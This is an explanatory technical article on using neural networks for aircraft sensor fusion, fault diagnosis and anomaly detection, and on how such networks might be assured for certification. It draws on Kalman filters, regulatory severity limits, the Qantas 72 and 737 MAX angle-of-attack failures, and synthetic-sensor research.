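# Neural networks for aircraft data fusion, fault diagnosis and anomaly detection: how they can be assured for safety-critical use

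## What do these systems do, and how safe must they be?

An aircraft has sensors for airspeed, altitude, attitude, temperature, engine condition and more, and its computers turn their readings into values that pilots and automatic controls can use. Sensors can ice up, drift, clog or break, so the computers must also detect bad readings and identify what has failed. Engineers have long used hand-designed equations and logic for this. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead, can do parts of the job, and aviation authorities have to decide what evidence would justify relying on one. That depends mostly on what an error could cause, which ranges from an unnecessary fuel pump repair to a bad value making the flight controls push the nose down close to the ground.

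### One quantity, four tasks

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the airflow separates from the wing, lift drops and the aircraft stalls. On many aircraft, a small vane on the side of the fuselage swivels to line up with the passing air, and an electrical sensor reads its position. Air bends as it flows round the nose, so the vane measures only the local angle. An air data computer converts this into the angle relative to the undisturbed air ahead. The result goes to the stall warning, sometimes to a cockpit display and, on aircraft with computerised controls, to the flight control computer. Four kinds of processing can take place between the sensor and these systems.

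Turbulence, vibration and electrical noise make the raw signal jitter, and filtering smooths it. A common tool is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the aircraft's state from a model of its motion, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving less weight to measurements with a larger expected error. Heavier smoothing delays the filter's response to real changes, so a stall warning may come too late to be much use.

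Data fusion combines several sources into one estimate. Most large aircraft have more than one vane, and other instruments bear on the same quantity. In still air with the wings level, the angle of attack α is roughly the pitch angle θ (how far the nose points above the horizon) minus the flight path angle γ (how steeply the aircraft is actually climbing):

α ≈ θ − γ

An aircraft with its nose 5° up, climbing along a 2° path, is therefore flying at about 3°, whatever its vanes read.

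Fault diagnosis means detecting that something has failed, identifying which part, and estimating how badly. Suppose the left vane now reads 15° and the right one 4°. The disagreement is enough to detect a fault. The 3° estimate helps identify the faulty vane, because the residual (the difference between the reading and the estimate) is 12° on the left and only 1° on the right. How the residual changes over time helps distinguish a stuck vane from one with a constant offset.

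Anomaly detection flags data that differ from normal operation, so it doesn't need a list of known faults, and nobody has to have anticipated the cause. For example, it might flag readings from a vane that gives the right angle in steady flight but has begun to follow manoeuvres a fraction of a second later than it did last month. It can also flag a rare manoeuvre when nothing is wrong.

### What a neural network is

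A neural network is a formula containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. *Safety Analysis of a Certifiable Air Data System Based on Synthetic Sensors* (Lerro and Battipede, 2021) describes a small one that estimates angle of attack without a vane. It takes 16 inputs, including airspeed, accelerations, rates of rotation and control positions. Each of 24 units multiplies every input by its own weight, adds the results and an adjustable constant, and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve. A final unit combines the 24 outputs into a correction to θ − γ, the pitch angle minus the flight-path angle. The network has 433 adjustable numbers in total. During training, an algorithm runs the formula on examples with known answers and changes the weights little by little to reduce the error. Developers normally freeze the weights before the network flies.

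A frozen network always gives the same output for the same inputs. Lerro and Battipede chose a pretrained network partly because this determinism should make certification easier. But a deterministic network can still be wrong, and it will repeat the error whenever it receives the same inputs. A theorem guarantees that, with suitable weights, a network of this shape can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, but training may not have found those weights.

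### Three places to put one

On the ground, a network can analyse recorded flight data and advise maintenance staff that a part looks worn, or estimate its remaining useful life. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reviewed 70 articles on artificial intelligence in aerospace and classed 34% of the applications as predictive maintenance. A false alarm leads to a needless inspection or removal. A miss leaves a deteriorating part in service until something else catches it, usually a scheduled check or an ordinary cockpit warning. Misses are therefore tolerable only while those other safeguards stay in place. If an airline drops an inspection because the network has found nothing, it is relying on the network to do what the inspection did.

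In the air, a network can monitor another system and raise an alert or reject that system's output. A false alarm may take a healthy sensor out of use or distract the crew. A miss creates what the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a latent failure, one that goes undetected when it occurs. A latent failure often has no effect until something else fails and the crew or the flight computer turns to a backup that stopped working weeks ago. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large aircraft, therefore calls for manufacturers to eliminate serious latent failures where practical and limit how long the rest can stay hidden. One accepted method is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the hidden time below 1 in 1,000. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours could then stay broken and unnoticed for at most 100 hours.

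The third role is to supply data for flight control, where a computer may act on a wrong value before any person has looked at it. A falsely high angle-of-attack reading can lead it to push the nose down, as happened in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents. The severity depends on how much authority the computer has. For small single-engine aircraft, the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) suggests treating an unannounced autopilot malfunction as major if the autopilot has limited authority over one axis, hazardous if it has limited authority over several, and catastrophic if its authority is unlimited.

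### Severity and probability

Those words have fixed meanings. A failure condition is a failure or combination of failures, together with its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. Regulators classify each condition by the harm it could do, and require more harmful conditions to be rarer. The figures below are approximate upper limits on a condition's average probability per flight hour.

| Class | Effect | Large aircraft | Light single-engine aircraft |
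|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduced safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly reduced margins or more work, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Hazardous | Greatly reduced margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |

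Below minor comes a class with no safety effect and no probability requirement.

On a large aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours, so a failure at exactly that rate would have about a 9% chance of ever happening in the fleet. This fits the requirement's wording, "extremely improbable", which the FAA defines as not expected during the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type.

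British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from the standards they had written for Concorde in the 1960s, and the guidance in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), gives the arithmetic. Historically there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, which gives a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together. Checking that total would mean analysing every system on the aircraft at once, so the regulators assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's word, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

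Light aircraft have looser limits because the same reasoning starts from a higher accident rate. For single-engine aircraft under 6,000 pounds, the FAA starts with one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in restricted visibility. It attributes a tenth of these accidents to systems and divides that rate by ten failure conditions instead of a hundred, which gives a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour for each condition. The limit is 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁸ for heavier and more complex small aircraft, and commuter aircraft must meet the full 10⁻⁹.

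Besides meeting the numerical limit, a system may have no single failure that would be catastrophic, however low the calculated probability of that failure. One computer running one network therefore cannot be the only source of a value whose corruption would cause a crash. The FAA also does not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ when experience indicates that the failure can occur.

Errors are classed by the severity of their effects, and one network can make errors in several classes. Luettig and colleagues test a system that identifies lamps connected to an aircraft computer from their electrical behaviour. One network flags abnormal readings and a second classifies the lamp. Mistaking a healthy lamp for a broken one is a minor error because it only leads to early maintenance. Mistaking a broken lamp for a healthy one is major, since the lamp stays dark while the system counts it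 as working. If the system mistakes some other device for a lamp and drives current through it, it could start a fire, which Luettig and colleagues class as catastrophic. An accuracy figure that combines all these errors is of little use for a safety assessment.

### Why a wrong value is usually worse than no value

If a system warns that it has lost the angle of attack, the crew can fly by other instruments and the flight computer can switch to another source. If it outputs a wrong value without warning, everything that relies on that value keeps using it as if it were correct. For the small-aircraft system that Lerro and Battipede analysed, the aircraft manufacturer classed an announced loss of angle of attack in flight as hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and an erroneous angle as catastrophic, with a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

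The FAA also rates misleading information as more severe than lost information in its examples for large aircraft in *AC 25-11B* (2014), which covers cockpit displays. Losing all the primary attitude displays is major or hazardous, because a standby instrument remains, while misleading attitude on both primary displays is catastrophic. Losing required engine readings on more than one engine is hazardous, while misleading readings on more than one are catastrophic. The FAA explains that if the display shows more power than the engines are producing during take-off, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway or hit an obstacle just beyond it.

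The difference is even greater for the stick pusher, a device that pushes the control column forward to prevent a stall. On light aircraft, the FAA suggests rating its announced loss as minor if the stall warning still works. A pusher that fires when it should not is rated catastrophic, or hazardous if the pilot can override or quickly disconnect it.

Losing data is sometimes as dangerous as receiving misleading data. Losing every attitude display, including the standby, is as catastrophic as having them all mislead the crew, and an aircraft with fully electronic flight controls cannot do without those controls for even a short time. But where a backup exists, designers can often make a system safer by having it report a failure when its output is in doubt. Lerro and Battipede's air data computer tests its own electronics and, if it finds a serious fault, sends a predefined failure message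 in place of data. This is harder to arrange for a neural network, because it will normally produce a plausible-looking number even for an input quite unlike its training examples.

### From severity to development assurance

Failure probabilities work well for parts that wear out or break. Lerro and Battipede added up the probabilities for such parts and found that their system would give an erroneous angle of attack about once in 14,500 flight hours, nearly 70 times the acceptable rate. Almost all of that risk came from failure of the heater that keeps ice off the airspeed probe. The neural network added nothing to the total because the analysis counted lost functions and left out degraded accuracy.

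Yet a network can be wrong while every part is working. If its weights give a bad angle in some region of the flight envelope, they will do so every time the aircraft goes there, and a failure rate per hour describes this poorly. Design mistakes in ordinary software cause the same problem. The established answer is development assurance, which EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) defines as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors.

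The more severe a failure would be, the more rigorous those actions must be. For a primary system on a commuter aircraft, the FAA assigns level A, the most demanding, to catastrophic failure conditions, level B to hazardous ones, level C to major ones and level D to minor ones. On the lightest aircraft, even a catastrophic condition needs only level C. EASA likewise allows level A, B or C for catastrophic conditions on new vertical take-off aircraft, depending on the category. The lamp identifier would need level A for emergency lighting but level D for cabin lighting, even though it would use the same networks for both.

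A level is a statement about the thoroughness of the work, and carries no measured probability that an error remains. Four standards describe most of that work, and the scope of SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) shows how they divide it:

- ARP4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, including checks that the requirements are right and that the design meets them.
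- ARP4761 covers safety assessment, where engineers identify failure conditions, classify them and estimate their probabilities.
- DO-178C covers software, and fits networks badly because it relies on tracing code back to written requirements.
- DO-254 covers electronic hardware, including the programmable chips on which a network might run.

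## How do aircraft check their sensors without machine learning?

A computer can judge a sensor only by comparing its reading with something else, such as a duplicate sensor, a value calculated from other instruments, or a prediction made a moment earlier. The hand-written rules for these comparisons work well enough to be the standard a neural network has to meet. They have also failed in service, and one failure threw passengers against the ceiling of an Airbus.

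### Voting among duplicate sensors

When two angle-of-attack vanes disagree, a computer can't determine from them alone which one is wrong. With three, it can take the median, or middle value. If the vanes read 3.0°, 3.2° and 15°, the median is 3.2°, while the average is about 7°. If the bad vane then swings to 50°, the median is still 3.2°.

The Airbus A330 has three air data inertial reference units, which process measurements of the surrounding air and the aircraft's motion. *In-flight upset* (2011), an investigation report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes how the flight control computers used these units. For most quantities, the computers took the median of the three values. If one value stayed too far from the median for too long, they rejected the relevant part of that unit for the rest of the flight. They checked angle of attack 25 times a second and allowed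 a deviation to last one second. The limits on the size and duration of a deviation must be loose enough to avoid rejecting healthy sensors in gusty air, but tight enough to catch errors.

Voting fails when two sensors err in the same way, because they outvote the correct one. Airbus knew this and calculated that two units would fail together less than once in a billion flight hours. Such a figure depends on the failures being independent, but neighbouring vanes fly through the same ice and disturbed air.

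### Calculating a reading from other instruments

Analytical redundancy replaces the duplicate with a calculation. The pitch angle minus the flight path angle gives one estimate of angle of attack, and the lift equation gives another. Below the stall, a wing's lift grows roughly in proportion to its angle, so

α ≈ α₀ + 2nW / (ρV²Ak)

Here W is the aircraft's weight, n is lift divided by weight (measured by an accelerometer), ρ is air density, V is airspeed and A is wing area. α₀ is the angle at which the wing produces no lift, and k measures how quickly lift grows with angle. Engineers find α₀ and k through wind tunnel and flight tests, and both change when the flaps move.

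The comparison is useful because a vane and this formula are unlikely to fail for the same reason. But the formula squares the airspeed, so an airspeed reading 5% too low makes the calculated angle above α₀ about 10% too large. The formula also breaks down at the stall, where lift stops increasing with angle, so it is least reliable when it matters most for the stall warning. A neural synthetic sensor instead learns a relation of this kind from flight data.

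### The Kalman filter

A Kalman filter stores an estimate x and a variance P, which is the square of the estimate's typical error. Each time a reading arrives, it goes through three steps. For one quantity that a sensor measures directly, they are:

1. Predict: x⁻ = x + u and P⁻ = P + Q. The filter adds the change u that its model of the aircraft's motion expects since the last reading. Because the model is imperfect, the variance grows by Q.
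2. Compare: r = z − x⁻ and S = P⁻ + R. Here z is the reading and r the residual. R is the variance of the sensor's own error, so S is the variance the residual should have if the sensor is healthy.
3. Correct: K = P⁻/S, then x = x⁻ + Kr and P = (1 − K)P⁻. The gain K lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the reading moves the estimate.

Suppose the last estimate was 3.0° with a variance of 0.07, and the model predicts a rise of 0.2°. With Q = 0.02, the prediction is 3.2° with a variance of 0.09, or a typical error of 0.3°. The vane's typical error is 0.4°, so R = 0.16. That makes S = 0.25, and the residual's expected spread is √0.25 = 0.5°.

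If the vane reads 3.7°, the residual is 0.5°, or one spread, which is unremarkable. The gain is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, so the estimate moves from 3.2° to 3.38°.

If the vane reads 5.7° instead, the residual is 2.5°, or 5 times the expected spread of 0.5°. A common rule rejects any reading whose residual is more than 3 times the spread, so the filter skips the correction and keeps 3.2°. Without the test, the reading would have raised the estimate to 4.1°. The same residual would pass with a noisier sensor whose expected spread was 1°, so the filter tests this ratio instead of using a fixed limit in degrees.

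A single rejection does not prove that a sensor has failed. If errors are normally distributed, a healthy sensor's error exceeds three standard deviations about once in 370 readings, or every 15 seconds at 25 readings a second. Designers therefore wait for rejections to persist, but they can't wait long, because each rejection leaves the estimate uncorrected. Its variance then grows, which widens the band of acceptable readings. If the true angle stays at 3.2° and the vane sticks at 5.7°, the filter in this example rejects 23 readings in a row and accepts the 24th, less than a second after the fault began. Separate logic has to classify the vane as failed before then.

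The test can miss slow drift. If the vane's error grows by 0.01° per reading, the estimate follows it and the residual settles at about 0.03°, far inside the limit. After 40 seconds, both the vane and the estimate are about 10° too high. Detecting the drift requires a source that the vane has not influenced, such as pitch angle minus flight path angle.

Real filters track many quantities together. The estimate becomes a list of numbers, the variances become matrices, and the three steps keep the same form:

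x⁻ = Fx + Bu, P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q

r = z − Hx⁻, S = HP⁻Hᵀ + R

K = P⁻HᵀS⁻¹, x = x⁻ + Kr, P = (I − KH)P⁻

F and B describe the aircraft's motion, H converts the estimated quantities into the readings they should produce, and I is the identity matrix. The matrix P also records how errors in different quantities are correlated, so an airspeed reading can improve the estimate of an angle. The residual test compares rᵀS⁻¹r, the many-sensor version of the squared ratio, with a limit.

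### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending brief false values, or spikes. The unit labelled its air data as valid. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pushed the nose down, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew, 12 of them seriously.

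For angle of attack, the A330's computers did not use the median. One vane is on the left of the nose and the other two are close together on the right, so the right-hand pair can err together when the aircraft slips sideways through the air. On a test flight of the related A340 in December 1991, the right-hand pair were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the left vane, which was correct. Airbus redesigned the logic. The new version averaged the left vane and one right-hand vane, and used all three values as a check:

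- If either of the two averaged values strayed too far from the median, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- If the deviation lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight and afterwards averaged the two remaining values.
- When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next average without comparing it with the median. They then returned to normal operation, in which the angle they used could change only gradually.

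Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value during a manoeuvre, so the logic had to take a fresh one at that point. A single spike did no harm. Two could, if the first lasted less than a second and the second was present as the hold ended. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in simulation with this sequence:

| Time after first spike began | Left value | Angle the computers used |
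|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 s | First spike, lasting under 1 s | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 s | 50.6°, second spike | About 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 50.6° | About 26° |
| After 1.6 s | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

Two automatic functions responded to the high angle, one with 4° of nose-down elevator and the other with 6°, and the computers added the two commands. The limit on how fast the angle could change, which normally keeps sudden errors out, delayed the return to the correct value. For about 1.8 seconds the pilots' sidesticks could not affect the pitch. The aircraft descended 690 feet.

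The duplicate computers gave little protection because they all used the same algorithm. An internal cross-check in the first computer detected a discrepancy, and control passed to others, but a second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first.

Airbus's safety assessment had listed a pitch-down of this kind and rated it hazardous, but the only cause listed was two units failing at once. The engineers knew that spikes occurred, but in their experience there were very few per flight. The unit manufacturer's failure analysis did not include repeated spikes, and Airbus assumed that the algorithm could handle any problem in a single unit. The ATSB concluded that Airbus's engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically examining every type of input in each mode of operation, especially at the transitions between modes. Simple additions would also have helped,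 such as a limit on plausible values or a comparison between pitch and angle of attack.

Flight testing had almost no chance of finding it. This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the limit for a hazardous condition. The spiking fault itself occurred three times in 128 million hours of unit operation. One of those, in September 2006, involved the same unit on the same aircraft and produced false stall warnings over a 30-minute period, with no reported effect on the flight path.

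Hand-written logic can also meet a case its designers did not consider, even after expert review and simulation, but engineers can repair the fault once they know the case. Investigators traced the pitch-down to one step, the 1.2-second hold. According to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, Airbus's new version removes that hold, checks the consistency of the three values in other ways, and rejects a unit whose angle oscillates. All of Qantas's A330s had interim software with these changes by November 2009. Airbus also reviewed its other algorithms and found several lesser weaknesses to spikes.

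In the meantime, pilots had a new procedure for switching off a faulty unit. When the spikes returned on another Qantas A330 in December 2008, the crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. The faulty step had been readable in the logic for 16 years, but being able to read a rule helps far more once someone knows which case to check.

### The 737 MAX and Boeing's five monitors

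The Boeing 737 has two vanes, one on each side of the nose. On the original 737 MAX, a flight control function called MCAS used only one of them at a time. When that vane indicated too high an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down, and could do so repeatedly. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, the left vane read about 20° too high. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019, the left reading jumped to about 75° soon after take-off, while the right was about 15°. The two accidents killed 346 people, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

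Comparing the two vanes would have revealed both faults, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare them and stop if they disagree. But a disagreement does not show which vane is wrong, and a vane's reading also affects the displayed airspeed and altitude. In both accidents, the faulty reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall.

Boeing's enhanced angle-of-attack system identifies a faulty vane by comparing each vane's behavior with that of a working one. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes three of the system's five monitors. As the aircraft lifts off, a vane should briefly rotate to a high value. Once the aircraft has gained enough speed, the vane should settle near zero. After a bird strike, a vane can swing to a very high value and lose current to its heater, so the two signs together point to damage. When a monitor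 detects a fault, the software blocks the reading or substitutes a default value, and the pilots' displays show which vane has failed. Boeing also added a switch that silences the stick shaker, in case the monitors miss a fault.

The FAA approved the 737-10, which has the system, on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out two legal deadlines that run from this approval. Newly built MAX aircraft must have the system or an equivalent from one year after the approval, and every MAX in operation must have one from three years after it.

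Boeing reports that the monitors caught simulated failures that its pilots inserted during flight. Its engineers also searched several million 737 flight records for vane failures and concluded that the monitors would have caught every one they found. Boeing is describing its own product, however, and it gives neither the number of failures nor how often the monitors would have rejected a healthy vane. The FAA reviewed the design before approving it, but that does not supply the missing figures. Testing against past records also covers only faults that have already happened. For example, a search of Airbus's A330 records in September 2008 would have found no case in which one faulty unit had made the aircraft pitch down.

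## Can a neural network stand in for a sensor or a filter?

The hand-written checks all need something to compare a sensor with. A neural network can supply an extra estimate without another probe in the airflow, and it can also take over part of the calculation that turns readings into estimates. Engineers have used networks in air data and navigation systems in three ways:

- The network replaces the estimator. It takes in sensor signals and outputs the wanted quantity directly.
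- The network corrects an estimate. A physical formula gives a first value and the network adds an adjustment, which designers can limit to a few degrees.
- The network supplies part of a Kalman filter. The filter still predicts, compares and corrects, but the network provides something it needs, such as the gain or a term in its model.

### Estimating the angle from vibration

Turbulent air makes an aircraft's skin vibrate, and the vibration changes with speed and angle of attack. Smith, Swift and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements*, used this vibration to replace the estimator entirely. They glued piezoelectric sensors, which produce a voltage when bent, to the inside of a hollow steel cone and tested it in a wind tunnel at Mach 5 and Mach 8. Their network, which has about 200,000 weights, takes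 16 milliseconds of signal from a row of 48 sensors and outputs two components of velocity, which give the angle of attack. After a filter smoothed out jumps in the output, the mean error was 0.44°.

Nothing sits outside the skin, so there is no vane to freeze. But the test was easier than it looks from the error figure. Each wind tunnel run lasted 16 seconds, and the network trained on data from before and after the 1.6 seconds used to test it. In three of the nine runs at non-zero angles, the cone stayed at 9° throughout, so a network could have given the right answer just by recognising the run. The experiment doesn't show how the network would do on a run missing from its training data, let alone on an aircraft with engines shaking the same skin.

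### Correcting a formula

Lerro and Battipede give their network a smaller job. It adds a correction Δα to the estimate α̂ from pitch and flight path:

α = α̂ + Δα, where α̂ = θ − γ and γ = arctan(climb rate / airspeed)

The climb rate comes from a satellite receiver. The network's 16 inputs include α̂ itself and six control and engine settings.

The control settings matter because motion sensors alone cannot determine the angle. *Techniques for effective virtual sensor development and implementation* (Brandl, 2020) shows that infinitely many directions of airflow fit the same airspeed, acceleration and rotation. An accelerometer also can't distinguish a change in the aircraft's speed through the air from a change in the wind. Knowing how the wings and tail produce force narrows the possibilities, and the network has to learn this from flight data. The network is therefore specific to one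 type of aircraft.

### Is a frozen network easier to certify than a Kalman filter?

An ordinary Kalman filter is deterministic, because it gives the same outputs if it starts from the same estimate and receives the same readings in the same order. Lerro and Battipede's network therefore does not differ from such a filter in being deterministic, although they contrast the two on this point.

The real difference is that the frozen network has no memory. Its output depends only on its 16 current inputs, so a tester can reproduce any output by supplying 16 numbers. A filter's output also depends on the readings it has processed since it started, and a small error in its model can build up over a flight. Having no memory is an advantage for the network, though a narrower one than determinism would be.

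The filter's variance and residual let it estimate its own error and reject bad readings, and its equations make its assumptions about the aircraft's motion explicit. The frozen network's 433 weights provide none of this. In *Airborne Magnetic Anomaly Navigation with Neural-Network-Augmented Online Calibration*, Hager, Nebendahl and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite of Lerro and Battipede. They put their network inside a Kalman filter partly because aviation already accepts such filters.

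Neither argument establishes that the output is correct, and in wind a repeatable output can be wrong. Brandl and Battipede (2020), in *Effects of the Wind Field on the Synthetic Measurement*, tested the same 24-neuron design, trained on simulated flights in still air, in steady winds of up to 15.24 metres per second. The error starts in the formula, which uses the satellite receiver's measurement of climb relative to the ground, although the angle of attack depends on climb relative to the air. Suppose an aircraft holds its height at 60 metres per second in air that is rising at 2 metres per second. It is descending through that air at an angle of about 1.9°, so α̂ is about 1.9° too low. Rising air increases the angle of attack and brings the wing closer to a stall, but the formula leaves out that increase.

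When the vertical wind was below 2 metres per second, the simulated errors stayed small enough for a simple correction. Above that, they rose steeply and became more scattered. Brandl and Battipede had also checked whether the inputs stayed within the ranges covered by the training data. The check passed even though α̂ was wrong, because its value was still within the training range.

They then removed α̂ from the inputs and retrained the network to output the whole angle. Wind affected the new network less, but its error on test data was several degrees larger. At any wind speed, it did about as badly as the old one had in a wind of 15.24 metres per second. Both networks had trained only on data from still air, so adding wind to the training data might recover some of the lost accuracy. A direct measurement of vertical speed through the air would be better, but aircraft generally don't have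 one.

Ordinary sensor noise causes a smaller problem. Brandl, Coppa and Gili (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of a Certifiable Synthetic Sensor for Aerodynamic Angle Estimation*, added random errors to the inputs of the simulated system and measured how much its output changed. The uncertainty exceeded the project's specification in some regions, and most of it came from the network. One weak region was between 5° and 8° angle of attack with almost no sideslip, well inside the normal range of flight. Even at the same angles, the uncertainty varied between flight conditions, generally by less than 1° but in places by as much as 3°. A table giving one accuracy figure for each angle would therefore be wrong for some manoeuvres.

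### What the fault tree counts

Lerro and Battipede's figure of one erroneous angle of attack in about 14,500 flight hours comes from a fault tree, which starts from the unwanted event and works down to the part failures that could cause it. The analyst adds the probabilities of failures that can each cause the event alone, and multiplies the probabilities of failures that must happen together to cause it.

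| Failure | Probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Heater in the airspeed probe | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Probe tube and structure | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Piping and power cable | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pressure sensor | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Data from the flight control system | Below 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Both computer boards together | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Total | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The network needs airspeed to estimate the angle of attack, so the estimate depends on the probe's heater. Removing the vane therefore does not remove the exposure to ice. A frozen probe would corrupt both the airspeed and the angle-of-attack estimate, so this synthetic sensor is a poor check on the airspeed probe, though it could still help detect a faulty vane.

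Even if the heater never failed, the failure rates of the other parts would add up to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, just over the target of 10⁻⁶. Detecting heater failures would turn an erroneous output into an announced loss, but the heater's failure rate is almost seven times the 10⁻⁵ limit for announced losses.

Lerro and Battipede conclude that the quickest remedy is to fit more than one unit. If two units fail independently, multiplying their failure probabilities gives a chance of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ that both fail in the same hour. This calculation is reasonable for heaters that wear out separately, but not for the network, because two copies with the same weights and inputs will make the same error at the same moment. The A330's duplicate computers gave little protection for the same reason.

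The analysis left out degraded accuracy, so its figure of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ covers the hardware around the network but not the network's own errors, such as the one in rising air. That error could outweigh everything in the table. As an invented example, suppose a reading off by 2° counted as erroneous and the aircraft met air that caused such an error once every 100 flight hours. The rate would be 10⁻² per flight hour, more than 100 times the heater's. A real estimate would require a decision about how large an error is dangerous, plus data on how often the aircraft meets the conditions that produce it.

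### From the simulator to the aircraft

An earlier version of this sensor has flown on a G70, an Italian ultralight with a maximum take-off weight of 600 kilograms. The sensor had 11 inputs, none of them control positions, and Brandl's simplest network for it had 13 hidden neurons. Vanes on a boom under the right wing supplied the reference angle. The sensor had worked in simulation, but its uncertainty was higher on flight data, and Brandl spends much of the thesis trying to reduce it.

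The usable recordings came from seven flight segments in June 2017 and totalled about 2 hours and 23 minutes. Five segments contained sawtooth glides, in which the aircraft repeatedly climbs and descends between two heights. Two contained the phugoid, a slow exchange of height and speed. Two contained attempts to start a Dutch roll, a combined rolling and yawing motion, but the aircraft damped it too strongly for it to show. Only one segment, eight minutes long, contained steady sideslips.

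Brandl also discarded every section of flight with the flaps extended, because flaps change the relation between lift and angle of attack. The results therefore exclude most low-speed flying near the ground, where a stall is hardest to recover from. With more data, one network might learn to handle flaps both extended and retracted, but Brandl did not test this.

Steady flight was also scarce in the flight data, since test pilots spend their time on manoeuvres. Brandl estimated that there was one steady entry for every 100,000 dynamic ones. The exact ratio is doubtful, because a search program also found about 100 steady conditions there. Still, the imbalance made the sensor's estimates less certain in steady flight than during manoeuvres, though steady flight ought to be easier.

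Choosing the training data differently helped most. Brandl split the recordings into ten parts by manoeuvre and trained the network ten times, leaving out a different part each time. The best of the ten networks had a squared error 81.4% below their average, so its typical error was about 57% smaller. Its training data left out only some of the sawtooth glides, and Brandl took this as a sign that the other manoeuvres were essential for training.

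The chosen network may have done well because it had the easiest of the ten tests. It was tested on some sawtooth glides left out of its training data, but that data still contained more examples of sawtooth glides than of any other manoeuvre. The chosen network also had smaller and more even errors than a baseline network across the whole dataset, but it had trained on most of that data, while the baseline had trained on a single recording of 1,900 seconds.

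Larger networks were not generally better. The output of one with three layers of 20 neurons, trained on the baseline recording, diverged from the others for about 45 seconds on another stretch of flight and at one point dropped by 5°. The 13-neuron network did not fail on the same stretch. Brandl attributes the failure to overfitting, in which a network with too many weights for its data fits the peculiarities of its training examples and performs badly on other data.

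Brandl also tried data augmentation, adding 475 simulated G70 flights to the training data. Each lasted 100 seconds and began with a small disturbance from steady flight. The added flights filled the gap in the data but did not improve the sensor, and the spread of its errors grew. The simulated aircraft was not close enough to the real one. Its slow pitching oscillation, the phugoid, had the right period of 18 seconds, but its faster pitching oscillation took 2.9 seconds per cycle, compared with 1.5 in flight. The propeller's geometry was unknown, and nobody had recorded the throttle setting.

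A second attempt used a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. Each variable looked realistic on its own. But in real steady flight, lift plotted against angle follows a separate line for each flap setting, and the generated data did not show these lines. Brandl judged the data unfit for training.

In a side experiment in the thesis, Brandl used a search program to find an explicit formula for the correction Δα. The resulting formula had about eight terms and accounted for more than 99.6% of the variation in the data used to fit it. Brandl set the method aside because the search took 5.5 hours, far longer than training a network. But the search only has to run once, on the ground, and it produces an equation that engineers can read and analyse. The formula would still need testing on separate flights, and any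 error in α̂ would carry over into it. If such a short formula does nearly as well as the network, a developer should have to explain what the network adds.

### Networks inside a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter's gain depends on how large its designer thinks the errors are. In the earlier example, the vane's typical error was 0.4° and the gain was 0.36. If the designer had mistakenly assumed an error of 0.1°, the gain would have been 0.9, and the estimate would have followed almost all of the vane's noise.

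*KalmanNet* (Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2021) keeps the Kalman filter's model of motion and its three steps, but gets the gain from a recurrent network, which carries a memory of earlier inputs. In the paper's numerical tests, it outperformed classic filters on nonlinear problems, including filters with an accurate model. On a linear problem with a fully known model and normally distributed errors, it cannot outperform the ordinary Kalman filter, which is already optimal.

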